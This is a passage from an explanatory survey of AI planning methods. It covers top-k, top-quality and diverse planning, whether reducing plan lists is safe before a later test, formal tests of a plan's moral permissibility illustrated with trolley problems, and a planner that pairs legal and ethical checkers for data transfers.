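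The experiment compared both planners on 2,262 tasks, with up to 10,000 plans per task and a limit of 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory. SYM-K-LL solved substantially more tasks than SYM-K-GNT for every k above 1, in every search direction. The gap was almost as large in domains without free actions, so getting stuck in free loops was not the only cause. Most of the gap came from SYM-K-GNT generating plans that it then discarded. SYM-K-GNT can still be the better choice in domains with few loops, where its simpler reconstruction is an advantage.

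Von Tschammer and colleagues don't recommend removing loops in every case. The exceptions they mention are unknown preferences, simplified models, where a plan with a loop may correspond to a sensible plan in the full model, and requirements on the course of a plan. For instance, if somebody wants the robot to put the ball down in room A before leaving, every acceptable plan has a loop.

### Counting reorderings once

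Removing loops doesn't help in the package example, because none of the 6,602,112 cheapest plans has a loop. Katz, Sohrabi and Udrea have a different complaint, that k is often arbitrary. In top-quality planning, the user sets a cost limit q instead of k, and the planner returns all plans that cost at most q. For the robot task with q = 6, this gives the three plans of cost 3 or 5.

The unordered version treats two plans as equivalent if they contain the same actions, each the same number of times. The planner must return at least one plan from each group of equivalent plans. Two plans are then enough to represent all the cheapest plans in the package example.

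What counts as the same action depends on the model. In Speck's example, a drone photographs two places, and the user may care which comes first. If the model has one flight action per destination, both orders contain the same actions, so the planner merges them. If it has a separate action for each pair of start and destination, the orders contain different flights, so both stay on the list.

The planner works much like FORBID-K, but the rewritten task counts how often the agent uses each action instead of recording the agent's position in a forbidden plan. Each plan found so far has a flag, which turns off when the agent uses some action more often than that plan does. All the flags must be off at the goal. Reorderings of a known plan never turn off that plan's flag, so the rewritten task excludes them.

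It also excludes any plan that uses only some of a known plan's actions. This does no harm if the underlying planner always returns the shortest of the cheapest plans, because it would already have found the shorter plan. The process ends when the next plan costs more than q.

Katz and colleagues tested this planner on 1,797 tasks against FORBID-K, which they asked for up to a million plans:

| Cost limit | Unordered planner | FORBID-K |
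|---|---|---|
| Cheapest cost | 398 tasks | 282 tasks |
| 5% above | 353 | 254 |
| 10% above | 292 | 199 |
| 20% above | 209 | 124 |

FORBID-K produced the full million plans for 211 tasks. In 210 of these, every plan had the lowest possible cost, so a million plans were too few to reach even the second-lowest cost. The experiment doesn't show how SYM-K or the newer versions of K* would have compared.

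### Leaving out extra actions

Merging reorderings doesn't remove the robot's padded plans, because each extra round adds actions. In *Who Needs These Operators Anyway*, Katz and Sohrabi (2022) also leave out any plan that contains all the actions of another plan on the list plus extra ones. Every padded robot plan contains all the cheapest plan's actions, so only the cheapest plan remains.

To enforce this, the planner accepts a new plan only if it uses at least one action from each plan found so far less often than that plan does. The smallest list that meets the definition is finite and contains no plans with loops. In the elevator domain, by contrast, an unordered list is infinite.

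In a test limited to the cheapest plans, this method solved 361 of 1,797 tasks and the unordered method solved 337. A stricter version that ignores how often an action occurs solved 364. But the lists usually didn't get shorter. Of the 327 tasks all three methods solved, 277 had lists of the same length, and in the other 50 the stricter version cut the list by half on average.

### Which reductions are safe before a test?

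*Unifying and Certifying Top-Quality Planning* (Katz, Lee and Sohrabi, 2024) describes these methods in terms of a shared structure called dominance. A planner may omit a plan within the cost limit if a plan on the list dominates it, and the list must contain no plan that could be left out under this rule. Each method has its own definition of when one plan dominates another.

A reduction is safe for a later test if, for every omitted plan that would pass, the list still contains a passing plan that costs no more. The cheapest passing plan on the short list then costs the same as the cheapest one on the full list. If every plan on the short list fails, every plan within the cost limit fails.

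Removing loops from a plan doesn't affect a test of its final state, provided the state includes everything the test needs. Suppose a plan visits state s twice, and we cut the actions between the two visits. The later actions still start from s, so they work as before and lead to the same final state. The plan doesn't become more expensive, because no action has a negative cost.

A loopless planner never includes ringing a warning bell if the model has no variable for whether the robot has rung it. Ringing the bell then leaves the state unchanged, which counts as a loop. Adding the variable solves the problem, because the first ring then changes the state.

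Merging reorderings can discard an acceptable plan even when the state records everything. Suppose a robot has to close a garden gate and fetch a parcel, and each job takes one minute. After one minute, a toddler reaches the gate and, if it is open, walks onto the road. This is an exogenous action, an event that happens at a set time without the agent choosing it. The toddler is safe only if the robot closes the gate first. Both plans contain the same actions and have the same cost, so an unordered planner may keep only the harmful one. The test then rejects that plan, and the user wrongly concludes that no acceptable plan exists within the cost limit.

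Reordering can also change the final state. A robot that has to clean a kitchen and a nursery ends up in whichever room it cleans last. If a baby is asleep in the nursery by then, it is better for the robot to finish in the kitchen.

Dropping plans with extra actions is riskier still. Suppose the goal in the gate example requires only the parcel. Closing the gate then counts as an extra action, so the plan that just fetches the parcel dominates the safe plan, which closes the gate first. The safe plan is therefore missing from the list however high the user sets the cost limit.

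The same reasoning gives the following results for other kinds of test, where "unsafe" means that the reduction can remove the only acceptable plans:

| What the test requires | Removing loops | Merging reorderings | Dropping extra actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forbidden action occurs | safe | safe | safe |
| The plan never enters a bad state | safe | unsafe | unsafe |
| The final state is acceptable | safe | unsafe | unsafe |
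| A required action occurs | unsafe | safe | unsafe |
| Actions occur in the right order or at the right time | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |

If a test depends on order, the user can treat each plan on an unordered list as a representative and try its other orders before rejecting it. Katz, Sohrabi and Udrea point out that a program can wait to generate these orders until somebody needs them. Generating them may still take a long time. In their experiments, the program sometimes failed to list all the orders of even the first plan within 30 minutes. In the package example, each of the two representatives stands for 3,301,056 plans.

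When every plan fails, it also matters whether the list is complete. Katz and colleagues show how to check this by forbidding every plan on the list, along with all the plans it dominates, and then looking for a proof that the remaining task has no plan within the cost limit. Such a proof shows that the list is complete, but we can conclude that no acceptable plan exists only if the reduction is safe.

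### Keeping only the orders that matter

*Some Orders Are Important*, the 2024 paper on partial order reduction, offers a compromise between keeping every order of the same actions and keeping only one. The user names a set X of actions whose order matters. Two plans are equivalent if they contain the same actions and the actions in X come in the same order.

For example, suppose a robot has to wash a cup and then dry it, and it can sweep the floor at any point. There are three plans:

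- wash, dry, sweep;
- wash, sweep, dry;
- sweep, wash, dry.

If X contains drying and sweeping, the last two plans are equivalent, because in both the robot sweeps before it dries the cup. The planner therefore needs two plans instead of three.

The paper argues that order may matter even when the model allows any order, because users may have preferences that the model leaves out and because the model may lack a precondition or an effect. The researchers chose the important actions by hand in 52 domains and looked for all the cheapest plans that weren't equivalent. Running a top-quality planner and filtering its output solved 450 of 1,555 tasks, while skipping unimportant orders during the search solved 516. In one task the list shrank from about four million plans to eight.

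When harm depends on timing, X must be chosen carefully. If X contains only closing the gate and fetching the parcel, the planner distinguishes the two orders in the toddler example. But suppose the robot also has to sweep the path, which takes another minute. It can sweep either after the other two jobs or before them. Both plans close the gate before fetching the parcel, so they are equivalent, but only the plan that sweeps last protects the toddler. To be safe, X would have to include every action that can delay closing the gate. In a task where every action takes time, that may be all of them, and the planner would then have no equivalent plans to merge.

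### Choosing plans that differ

Diverse planning looks for a set of plans that differ from one another, and so needs a measure of difference. A common one, which Katz and Sohrabi (2020) describe in *Reshaping Diverse Planning*, compares the sets of actions A and B in two plans:

distance = 1 − (number of actions in both A and B) / (number of actions in A or B).

One route from the airport to the hotel uses the train and the subway, and another uses the train and a short taxi ride. They share one of three different actions, so their distance is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. A taxi ride all the way shares no action with either route, so its distance from both is 1.

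This measure ignores order and repetition. The two plans that close the gate and fetch the parcel in different orders have a distance of 0, although one of them endangers a toddler. Other measures compare the states the plans pass through at each step, which can distinguish such plans.

Scoring the whole set also requires combining the distances between pairs. An average can hide duplicates. If two of ten plans have a distance of 0 and all other pairs have a distance of 1, the average is still 0.98. The smallest distance in the set is 0, which reveals the duplicates.

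Katz and Sohrabi classify diverse planning problems by their requirements for the plans' cost and diversity. The user can set no requirement for each, set a minimum standard, or require the best possible value. Top-k planning requires the best possible cost and has no diversity requirement. They knew of no planner for the opposite problem, finding the most diverse set of plans at any cost, and saw no obvious way to build one without first generating all the plans.

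Many planners therefore generate a large pool of plans and then select a subset. Katz and Sohrabi's planner creates its pool by repeatedly solving the task with a fast planner that doesn't guarantee the lowest cost, each time forbidding the plans it has already found. Because the selection comes afterwards, the user can change the measure of distance between plans without changing the planner.

Choosing plans one at a time is simpler but can fail. Suppose plan x is close to both y and z, while y and z are far apart. A planner that picks x first and never drops it can't find two plans far enough apart, even though y and z are. Katz and Sohrabi point out this weakness in LPG-d, an earlier diverse planner.

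Diverse plans are less likely to all fail for the same reason, provided the distance between them is based on properties relevant to the test. But selecting for diversity doesn't guarantee keeping an acceptable plan for every test. The planner may leave one out because it resembles an unacceptable plan or because the list is full. So even if all the selected plans fail, one that was left out may pass.

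*Behaviour Planning* replaces the single distance with features the user chooses, such as how many rovers a plan uses and the order in which they collect samples. Each combination of values is a "behaviour". To find plans with different behaviours, the planner finds one plan, forbids its whole behaviour and searches again. In one example, a set of three plans scored 0.81 for diversity of actions but covered two behaviours, while another set scored 0.55 and covered three. If a test depends only on the chosen features, trying one plan for each behaviour shows whether any plan would pass.

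*From Stories to Cities to Games* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to three practical cases. In a version of the Aladdin story, the goal is that some pair of characters marries, and the feature is who marries whom, so the planner produces stories with different endings. For the town of St Andrews, it produces land-use plans with different scores for sustainability and diversity. In a Super Mario level, it finds ways to win that involve either killing or avoiding an enemy. The case studies don't require low-cost plans, so even if a plan passed a later test, a cheaper one with the same behaviour might exist.

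## How can a finished plan be tested for moral permissibility?

A program can test a finished plan by simulating it in the model, checking the outcome for harm and working out whether the plan caused that harm. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel defined tests for six ethical principles in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (2019) and published an extended version, *Evaluation of the Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, in 2020. The principles often conflict on whether a plan is permissible, and two of the tests are computationally as hard as planning.

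### What the tests need to know

An ordinary planning task contains no information about which outcomes are good or bad. Lindner and colleagues start from a task with conditional effects and add three things:

- Exogenous actions, such as the toddler's arrival at the garden gate. In each time step the agent acts first, and then every event due at that time takes place if its preconditions hold.
- An empty action, which changes nothing and so lets the agent wait. If a plan ends before the last event, the test extends it with empty actions.
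- A utility for every fact (a variable with a particular value) and for every action the agent can take. A negative number means morally bad, zero means neutral and a positive number means good.

The utility of a state is the sum of the utilities of its facts. An action's utility represents whether the action is right or wrong in itself, and isn't part of this sum. Utilities are also separate from costs, so a planner can order plans by cost without any information about their moral value.

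Classical planning has no exogenous actions, so generating such plans with a top-k planner requires rewriting the events. One way is to add a clock that advances with every action, including waiting, and to turn each event into conditional effects that occur when the clock reaches the event's time.

### Why the whole plan matters

Earlier work on machine ethics mostly judged one action at a time. Lindner and colleagues object that this approach can rule out a good plan because of one bad step. Suppose a robot has to break a window to bring an inhaler to somebody who can't breathe. Breaking the window makes things slightly worse, so a utilitarian judge who looks only at the next state would forbid it. A judge who looks at the end of the plan would allow it because the person survives.

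Judging each action separately can also miss harm that the actions cause together. Pouring bleach into an empty bucket is harmless, and so is pouring in ammonia, but a robot that does both produces a toxic gas. The order of the actions can matter too, as in the example of the gate and the parcel.

### The six principles

In the following definitions, a harm is a fact with negative utility that holds in the plan's final state.

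1. **Deontological principle.** A plan is permissible if none of its actions has a negative utility.
2. **Utilitarian principle.** A plan is permissible if no reachable state has a higher utility than the plan's final state.
3. **Do-no-harm principle.** A plan is permissible if every harm would remain no matter which of the plan's actions one replaced with empty actions.
4. **Asimovian principle.** A plan is permissible if, for every harm, the agent had no alternative that would have ended without it.
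5. **Do-no-instrumental-harm principle.** A plan is permissible if no harm is a means to any part of the goal.
6. **Principle of double effect.** A plan is permissible if it meets five conditions: (1) it satisfies the deontological principle; (2) at least one goal fact is good; (3) no goal fact is bad; (4) it satisfies the do-no-instrumental-harm principle; (5) its final state has a utility above zero.

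The moment just before an accident is a reachable state with a high utility, because everybody is still unharmed. When Lindner and colleagues apply the utilitarian definition in their examples, however, they compare only the states that remain after all the events have taken place.

The Asimovian principle takes its name from Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure people or, through inaction, let them come to harm. It is stricter than the do-no-harm principle. Every plan that satisfies it also satisfies do-no-harm, because the agent's alternatives include leaving out some of the plan's actions.

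According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, the principle of double effect sometimes permits causing a harm as a foreseen side effect of a good result, even where it would forbid causing the same harm as a means to that result.

### Leaving out parts of a plan

The do-no-harm test simulates what would have happened if the agent had left out part of the plan, and the test for means simulates what would have happened if an action had lacked one of its effects. If either change makes a later action impossible, the simulation skips that action and continues with the next one.

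Lindner and colleagues call a fact m a means to a goal fact g if the plan achieves g, but would fail to achieve it if we deleted m from the effects of some of the actions. The definition allows deletion from several actions at once because deleting m from one action may not be enough. Suppose a robot has to make an object visible, so it switches on an electric light and also lights a candle. Intuitively, the lit room is a means to making the object visible. But if we delete the effect "the room is lit" from only one of these actions, the other still lights the room. The object stays in the dark only if we delete the effect from both.

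Deleting every occurrence of an effect doesn't always work either. Suppose a robot presses a light switch twice, and each press toggles the light. Deleting both presses leaves the light as it would be after the full plan, but deleting only one leaves it in the opposite state. A reliable test therefore has to consider every combination of deletions.

The same applies to harm. If a baby is sleeping in the room and any light will wake it, the baby still wakes when the plan leaves out only the candle or only the electric light. It stays asleep when the plan leaves out both, so under the do-no-harm test, the plan counts as causing the harm.

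An earlier definition of means did not use this kind of simulation. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, formalised the principle in a powerful logic and sketched how to apply it to planning. In that sketch, one effect is a means to another if some action needs the first effect and a later action produces the second. The 2018 workshop version of Lindner and colleagues' paper gives a counterexample. A robot announces tea, which makes Bob and Alice want some, and then serves Bob first and Alice second. Serving Bob requires that he wants tea, and Alice gets hers later, so the definition wrongly counts Bob's wish as a means to Alice's tea. In the simulation, deleting Bob's wish leaves him without tea, but Alice still gets hers.

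Timing can also affect whether a plan is permissible. Suppose the robot fetches the parcel first and closes the gate a minute too late. If we replace fetching the parcel with an empty action, the robot waits for a minute and still closes the gate too late. The toddler is still harmed, so the robot failed to prevent the harm but didn't cause it, and the do-no-harm principle permits the plan. The Asimovian principle forbids it, because the robot could have closed the gate first.

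The 2018 version describes deleting actions instead of replacing them with empty ones. This difference matters to a programmer implementing the test because deletion, taken literally, would make the gate close a minute earlier, which would save the toddler and make the plan impermissible.

### Two trolley problems

Lindner and colleagues test the principles on two well-known thought experiments. In the classical trolley problem, a runaway tram is about to kill five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the tram is to push a big man off a bridge onto the track, which kills him.

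In the lever model, the variables are the state of the one man, the state of the five, the position of the tram and the position of the lever. The bystander's only action besides waiting is to pull the lever, which has utility 0. The tram's movement is an exogenous action. At time 1 the tram enters the track that the lever selects, and at time 2 it kills whoever is there. The bystander can therefore divert the tram only by pulling the lever at time 0.

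In the simpler footbridge model, the man is either on the bridge or dead on the track, and the tram kills the five at time 1 if he is still on the bridge. Pushing him has a utility of −1 because the model treats it as wrong in itself.

In both models the one man counts 1 if he lives and −1 if he dies, the five together count 5 or −5, and the goal is that the five survive. The final state has a utility of 5 − 1 = 4 if the agent acts and 1 − 5 = −4 if it doesn't. The six principles give these verdicts:

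| Principle | Pulling the lever | Pushing the man |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | permissible: pulling a lever is neutral | impermissible: pushing somebody is bad in itself |
| Utilitarian | permissible: 4 is the highest utility within reach | permissible: 4 is the highest utility within reach |
| Do-no-harm | impermissible: without the pull, the man would live | impermissible: without the push, the man would live |
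| Asimovian | impermissible: doing nothing would avoid his death | impermissible: doing nothing would avoid his death |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | permissible: the five would survive even if the tram didn't kill him | impermissible: if he were not dead on the track, the tram would kill the five |
| Double effect | permissible: all five conditions hold | impermissible: conditions 1 and 4 fail |

Many people find it acceptable to pull the lever but not to push the man. The deontological, do-no-instrumental-harm and double-effect principles all match this pattern, so these two cases can't show which of the three describes people's judgments best.

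Doing nothing passes the deontological and do-no-harm tests, since the agent performs no action that could be bad or cause harm. It fails the utilitarian and Asimovian tests. Under the Asimovian principle, then, no plan is permissible in either case, because each death is avoidable and the principle doesn't consider that avoiding one leads to the other. If every plan in a user's list fails this test, the reason may be a dilemma, and asking for more plans won't resolve it.

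### What the tests cost

Lindner and colleagues also determined how hard each test is in the worst case:

| Tests | Complexity | What the test has to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | polynomial time | each action once |
| Do-no-harm, do-no-instrumental-harm, double effect | co-NP-complete | combinations of the plan's actions or effects |
| Utilitarian, Asimovian | PSPACE-complete | everything the agent could have done |

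The class co-NP, the counterpart of NP, contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "no" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. A proof that a plan fails the do-no-harm test only has to name one harm and the actions whose omission would prevent it. A computer can check this by running the plan without those actions. A plan that passes may have no such short proof, because every harm would have to remain whichever actions the plan omitted.

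The hardness proof turns a logical formula into a plan. The plan's first actions each set one variable to true, so choosing which of them to leave out means choosing which variables are false. The next actions check the parts of the formula. If all the parts hold, one action removes a harm, and the last action brings it back. Omitting actions can prevent the harm if and only if some choice of values satisfies the formula, and deciding whether such a choice exists is a standard NP-complete problem.

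A plan with 20 actions has 2^20 versions, or about a million, and one with 30 actions has more than a billion. Many plans can be tested without searching through these versions. If the final state contains no harm, the plan immediately passes the do-no-harm, Asimovian and do-no-instrumental-harm tests.

If there is a harm, the program can run all versions of the plan side by side, with the agent either performing each action or waiting, and keep only the distinct states reached after each step. For example, thirty presses of a light switch have over a billion versions but only two distinct states. Each step uses the same image operation as symbolic search. The number of states can still grow exponentially in the worst case. One can also build the principle into the planner, as Benninger (2018) tried with do-no-harm in *Moral Planning*.

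The utilitarian test is harder because the result depends on what other plans could achieve. Any planning task can be extended with two buttons, each worth 1 when pressed. The first always works, and the second works only once the original goal holds. Everything else is worth 0. The plan of pressing just the first button has a utility of 1, and it is permissible exactly if the agent can't reach the original goal, because otherwise the agent could press both buttons and get 2. Any program that performs the utilitarian test can therefore also decide whether a given planning task has a plan, and that problem is PSPACE-complete.

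A similar argument works for the Asimovian principle. If missing the goal is the only harm, doing nothing is permissible when the goal already holds or the agent cannot reach it.

*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) shows how quickly the number of alternatives grows. With n available actions, there are n(n + 1)/2 ways to choose one or two different actions, so ten actions give 55 candidates. Order can change the outcome, and counting different orders separately raises the number to 100. Counted the same way, there are almost ten million plans of up to ten different actions.

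### Alternatives that are not on the list

Comparing the plans in a top-k list with one another under the utilitarian and Asimovian principles can prove that a plan is impermissible, but not that it is permissible.

Suppose one plan on the list closes the gate before fetching the parcel, and another closes it afterwards. The first plan ends without an accident, which proves that the second violates both principles. But if every plan on the list endangers the toddler, they may all look equally good, even though a slightly less efficient plan would have avoided the accident.

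A longer list doesn't fully solve the problem, because the best alternative may not achieve the goal. In the lever problem, the Asimovian principle forbids pulling because doing nothing would save the one man. But doing nothing doesn't achieve the goal of saving the five, so it isn't a plan for this task, and a top-k planner won't return it however large k is. Likewise, a robot with the goal of delivering a parcel might do more good by abandoning the delivery to help an injured person.

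The program therefore needs a separate search. For the Asimovian principle, it can use a method from Lindner and colleagues' complexity proof. For each harm, the program drops the original goal and asks a planner for any course of action that ends without that harm. If the planner proves that none exists, the harm was unavoidable. For the utilitarian principle, the program has to find the highest utility the agent can reach, a problem that closely resembles oversubscription planning.

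Neither answer depends on which plan is being tested, so the program can reuse both for the whole list. If 50 plans involve only three different harms between them, three extra planner calls are enough for the Asimovian test. For the utilitarian test, the program needs to find the highest reachable utility only once and can then compare all 50 plans with it.

### How much depends on the model

Lindner and colleagues let the modeller choose the utilities. They don't require an action with bad effects to count as bad, because on a deontological view an action can be right or wrong regardless of its effects. The deontological test therefore only repeats the modeller's judgment. Pushing the man fails the test because the modeller gave it a utility of −1, and it would pass with a utility of 0.

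Most of the tests use only the sign of a utility. Exact numbers matter for the utilitarian principle and for condition 5 of double effect, but changing them can alter one verdict without altering the other. Suppose a modeller regards the survival of the five as normal and gives it a utility of 0 instead of 5, and gives their deaths −10 instead of −5. The difference between the two outcomes is still 10, so the utilitarian verdicts stay the same. But the goal fact is now neutral instead of good, and pulling the lever leads to a total utility of −1, so the plan fails conditions 2 and 5 and the principle of double effect forbids it.

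The choice of variables can matter just as much. In the footbridge model, "dead on the track" is a single fact, but the man's body stops the tram and his death contributes nothing. Suppose the model had separate variables for where he is and whether he is alive. If we deleted his death from the effects of pushing, he would still be on the track and the five would still survive. His death would therefore no longer be a means, and the do-no-instrumental-harm principle would permit pushing him. If the modeller also rated pushing as neutral, the principle of double effect would permit it too.

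Philosophers call this difficulty the problem of closeness, and the Stanford Encyclopedia lists it among the criticisms of double effect. One reply is to count being on the track in front of a tram as a harm in itself. This restores the expected verdict, but only because the modeller already knows what it should be.

Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022) use a simpler do-no-harm test in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*. Under this test, a plan causes a harm if the harm holds at the end and some action in the plan had it as an effect. This avoids the search through combinations but misses harm that comes about indirectly. In the original lever model, the man's death is an effect of the tram's movement, so the simpler test wouldn't attribute it to pulling the lever. Krarup and colleagues' own model makes the death a direct effect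 of pulling the lever.

Sarmiento, Cavalli and colleagues (2022) argue in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality in Ethical Decision Making Contexts* that this way of modelling makes pulling a lever resemble shooting somebody. In their view, the lever should affect only the tram, and the program should then work out the deaths from the chain of events, as the original lever model allows.

Uncertainty about utilities is easier to handle than a poor choice of variables. The planner's list doesn't depend on the utilities, so the user can retest the same plans with different utilities and see which verdicts change. If the variables change, the user must revise the task and generate the plans again.

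### Harm that comes and goes

The do-no-harm test checks only the final state for harms, so a plan can pass even if a robot injures somebody, as long as the robot heals the injury before the plan ends. Lindner and colleagues suggest adding a fact that becomes true when the harm occurs and then stays true, such as "somebody has been injured". The final state then records the harm, but only if the modeller thought to add the fact.

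A plan can also fail the test because of a harm that existed before the robot acted. Suppose a lamp is keeping a baby awake, and the robot switches it off and then on again. The plan leaves the lamp as it was, but the do-no-harm principle forbids it because the lamp would have stayed off if the robot had not switched it back on.

An older account treats both cases differently. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, wanted to stop software agents from obeying orders in destructive ways. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to free some disk space, and it deletes irreplaceable files that have no backup. They proposed two kinds of constraint:

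- *Dont-disturb* protects a condition throughout the plan. If the condition holds at the start, it must still hold after every action. The agent has to refuse an order that it can't carry out without breaking such a constraint.
- *Restore* requires only that a condition that holds at the start holds again at the end, for instance that the agent closes the drawers it has opened. The agent may ignore this constraint if it conflicts with the goal.

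Both constraints use the initial state as the standard of comparison. With the condition "nobody suffers this harm", the accounts compare as follows, provided that the goal doesn't require the harm:

| What the robot does | Do-no-harm | Dont-disturb | Restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes a harm and later repairs it | permissible | violated | satisfied |
| Ends an existing harm and then brings it back | impermissible | satisfied | satisfied |
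| Causes a lasting harm | impermissible | violated | violated |

Weld and Etzioni's constraints have practical advantages. They don't require utilities, which Weld and Etzioni avoided because searching for the best outcome might force an agent to examine every plan. A set of dont-disturb constraints is always consistent, since an agent that changes nothing satisfies all of them. Their planner can also detect a potential violation in polynomial time whenever it adds an action.

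But these constraints assume that only the agent changes the world. Sarmiento and colleagues describe a trolley case in which a hitman shoots one of the people on the tracks before the tram changes course. Leaving out the lever pull shows that the victim would have died anyway, whereas comparing only the beginning and the end makes the person at the lever seem to have caused the death. The do-no-harm test is therefore better at identifying which harms the agent caused when there are exogenous actions.

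### Harm with several causes

Leaving out an action doesn't show whether it caused a harm if somebody else would have caused the same harm anyway. Sarmiento and colleagues use the example of two factories, one making loudspeakers and one making life-saving medicine, that release waste water into a lake at the same time. Either release is enough to deprive a village of drinking water. If either factory had stayed closed, the other would still have polluted the lake, so by this reasoning neither factory caused the harm.

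Sarmiento and colleagues criticize earlier software by Lindner and others for this, because it evaluated actions one at a time. Testing combinations of actions solves the problem if both releases belong to the same plan, as with the candle and the electric light. But if a robot runs one factory and the other factory's release is an exogenous action in its model, the robot can omit only its own release. The village loses its water either way, so the plan passes the do-no-harm test.

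Sarmiento and colleagues formalise an alternative, the NESS test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright developed. A condition is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result. Each factory's release, together with the state of the lake and the village's water plant, forms such a set, so both factories are causes. If the loudspeaker factory had released its waste hours earlier, it alone would be the cause, since the village would already have been without water.

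Knowing the causes of the harm doesn't settle what the robot should do. If the other factory is certain to pollute the lake, keeping one factory closed saves nobody, and the do-no-harm test correctly treats the harm as unavoidable for the robot. But if a robot runs each factory and each assumes the other's release is inevitable, both plans pass the test and the village loses its water. When plans interact, the test therefore has to consider what the agents could achieve together.

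*Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (2023) later took up this problem. It calls an agent passively responsible for an outcome if the agent could have prevented it while the other agents kept to their plans. This definition is close to the Asimovian principle and fails in the factory case for the same reason. The paper therefore adds a more general notion, contributive responsibility. None of its definitions makes an agent responsible for an outcome that occurs in every possible joint plan.

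*Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (2024) provides algorithms for anticipating responsibility before acting and for attributing it afterwards. The algorithms use formulas about the whole course of events, which can express that nobody is ever injured. A test that checks only final states needs an extra variable to express this.

### Explaining conflicting verdicts

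Lindner and colleagues don't choose between the six principles. In the lever problem, no option satisfies all of them, since pulling the lever violates two and doing nothing violates others. If satisfying any one principle were enough, pushing the man would be acceptable as well. A user therefore has to decide which principle matters, and knowing why a plan failed helps them decide.

Krarup and colleagues generate such reasons automatically. If a plan contains two bad actions, their program can report that either one is enough to make the plan fail the deontological test, and that the user has to avoid both to make it pass. Users can also ask why the plan contains one action and not another. The program then looks for a plan with the suggested change and compares the verdicts on the two plans. An earlier paper, *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020), describes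 explanations for all the principles that Lindner and colleagues discussed.

To test whether such explanations help, Krarup and colleagues recruited 300 people online and analysed the answers of 245. Each participant read a robot's verdict on pulling the lever, with a reason based on the deontological, utilitarian or do-no-harm principle. They then predicted the same robot's verdict on pushing the man off the bridge, setting aside their own views.

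Participants who had read the utilitarian reason thought the robot was significantly more likely to approve of pushing. The deontological and utilitarian robots had both approved of pulling the lever, so participants couldn't have told them apart by the verdict alone. Some of the explanations also covered doing nothing, but this made no significant difference.

People can thus learn something about a robot's principle from a single sentence. But the study used plans with only one action, and an explanation for a plan with 20 actions may have to name several steps that together caused a harm.

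## How can plans be ranked by several values or by a user's preferences?

A moral test may leave many plans or none. A ranking only puts plans in order, so even the top plan may be terrible. Someone who has firm limits but needs a single plan can first use a test to remove the plans that break those limits, then rank the rest.

### A planner with a legal and an ethical checker

Hayashi, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *A New Planning Agent Architecture that Efficiently Integrates an Online Planner*, describe a system that does both. It plans how a company should move personal data between computers inside and outside the European Union, and it works in four steps:

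1. The planner proposes the cheapest plan that it has not yet proposed.
2. A legal checker examines every action in the plan and accepts the plan only if all of them are legal.
3. The system repeats these steps until it has a set number of legal plans or the planner runs out.
4. An ethical checker picks the best of the legal plans, and the system carries it out.

The planner is hierarchical, but like SYM-K it generates plans in order of cost. The checkers are separate programs because each country has its own norms, and writing down those norms takes different expertise from building a planner.

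The ethical checker uses six criteria, in this order of priority:

1. technical safety, or how secure the computers on the route are;
2. data sensitivity, or how many sensitive categories of data the plan uses;
3. bias in the processing;
4. efficiency, which depends on how busy the computers are;
5. regulatory protection, which depends on whether the computers are in the EU;
6. parsimony, or how little data the plan uses.

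This ranking is lexicographic, so a criterion matters only if two plans tie on every criterion above it. The checker can also give several criteria equal priority and use a vote when they rank plans differently, but in the experiments each criterion had a different priority.

In the base case, a user's data are at node 1, outside the EU. The system has to produce recommendations at node 4, inside the EU, and deliver them to node 7, outside it. Three recommendation programs are available:

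| Program | Data it needs | Sensitive categories | Bias level |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | c1, c2, c3, c4 | 1 | 2 |
| p2 | c2, c3, c5 | 2 | 1 |
| p3 | c1, c3, c6, c7, c8 | 1 | 3 |

The user hasn't allowed c4 to leave the EU, so the legal checker rejects plans that take c4 to node 7, which rules out p1. From the legal plans, the ethical checker chose one that goes directly from node 1 to node 4 and then to node 7. Based on the figures in the table, p3 is better than p2 on that route because it uses one sensitive category instead of two. p3 has the worst bias of the three programs, but bias matters only when plans tie on data sensitivity.

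Hayashi and colleagues tested the system in eight scenarios, with at most 16 plans each. In all but the base case, something changes while the system is carrying out its plan. In one, a user withdraws permission for some data just after the system has loaded it, so the system switches to a program that doesn't need that data. In another, node 7 becomes unsafe, and the ethical checker chooses a route through node 3 instead.

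In the default mode, the checkers request every fact they need from the planner and check the plans again after every action. In the subscription mode, each checker keeps its own copy of the facts that affect its norms, and the planner skips the new check if an action goes as expected and changes none of these facts. This cut computing time to an average of 48% of the baseline across the eight scenarios. In the base case, it fell from 1.38 to 0.46 seconds, and the number of messages between the programs fell from 16,916 to 25. Total computing time for all eight scenarios fell less, to 56% of the baseline, because the subscription mode saved relatively less in the slowest ones.

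Skipping checks accounted for most of the time saved. When the checkers kept copies of all facts, and so still had to check after almost every action, the number of messages fell to 0.37% of the baseline but computing time hardly changed. All three programs ran on one laptop, so sending messages took almost no time. The number of messages would affect the total time much more if the checkers were on servers in different countries.

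The experiments measured speed, not whether the system found the most ethical plan. Hayashi and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss that plan, because the planner selects candidates only by cost. Technical safety has the highest priority in the ranking, but it does not affect which plans reach the ethical checker. A task at a busy computer costs 10 instead of 1, so a route through a very secure but busy computer may not be among the 16 lowest-cost plans. Hayashi and colleagues suggest selecting candidates from several points of view, or consulting the checkers during the search.

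### Strict priority, weighted sums and votes

Suppose three legal plans have these scores out of 10, where higher is better:

| Plan | Safety | Privacy | Speed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 3 | 14 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 22 |
| C | 8 | 3 | 6 | 17 |

If safety is the top priority, plan A ranks first regardless of its poor scores for privacy and speed. Plan B ranks first by a wide margin if all criteria are weighted equally and summed.

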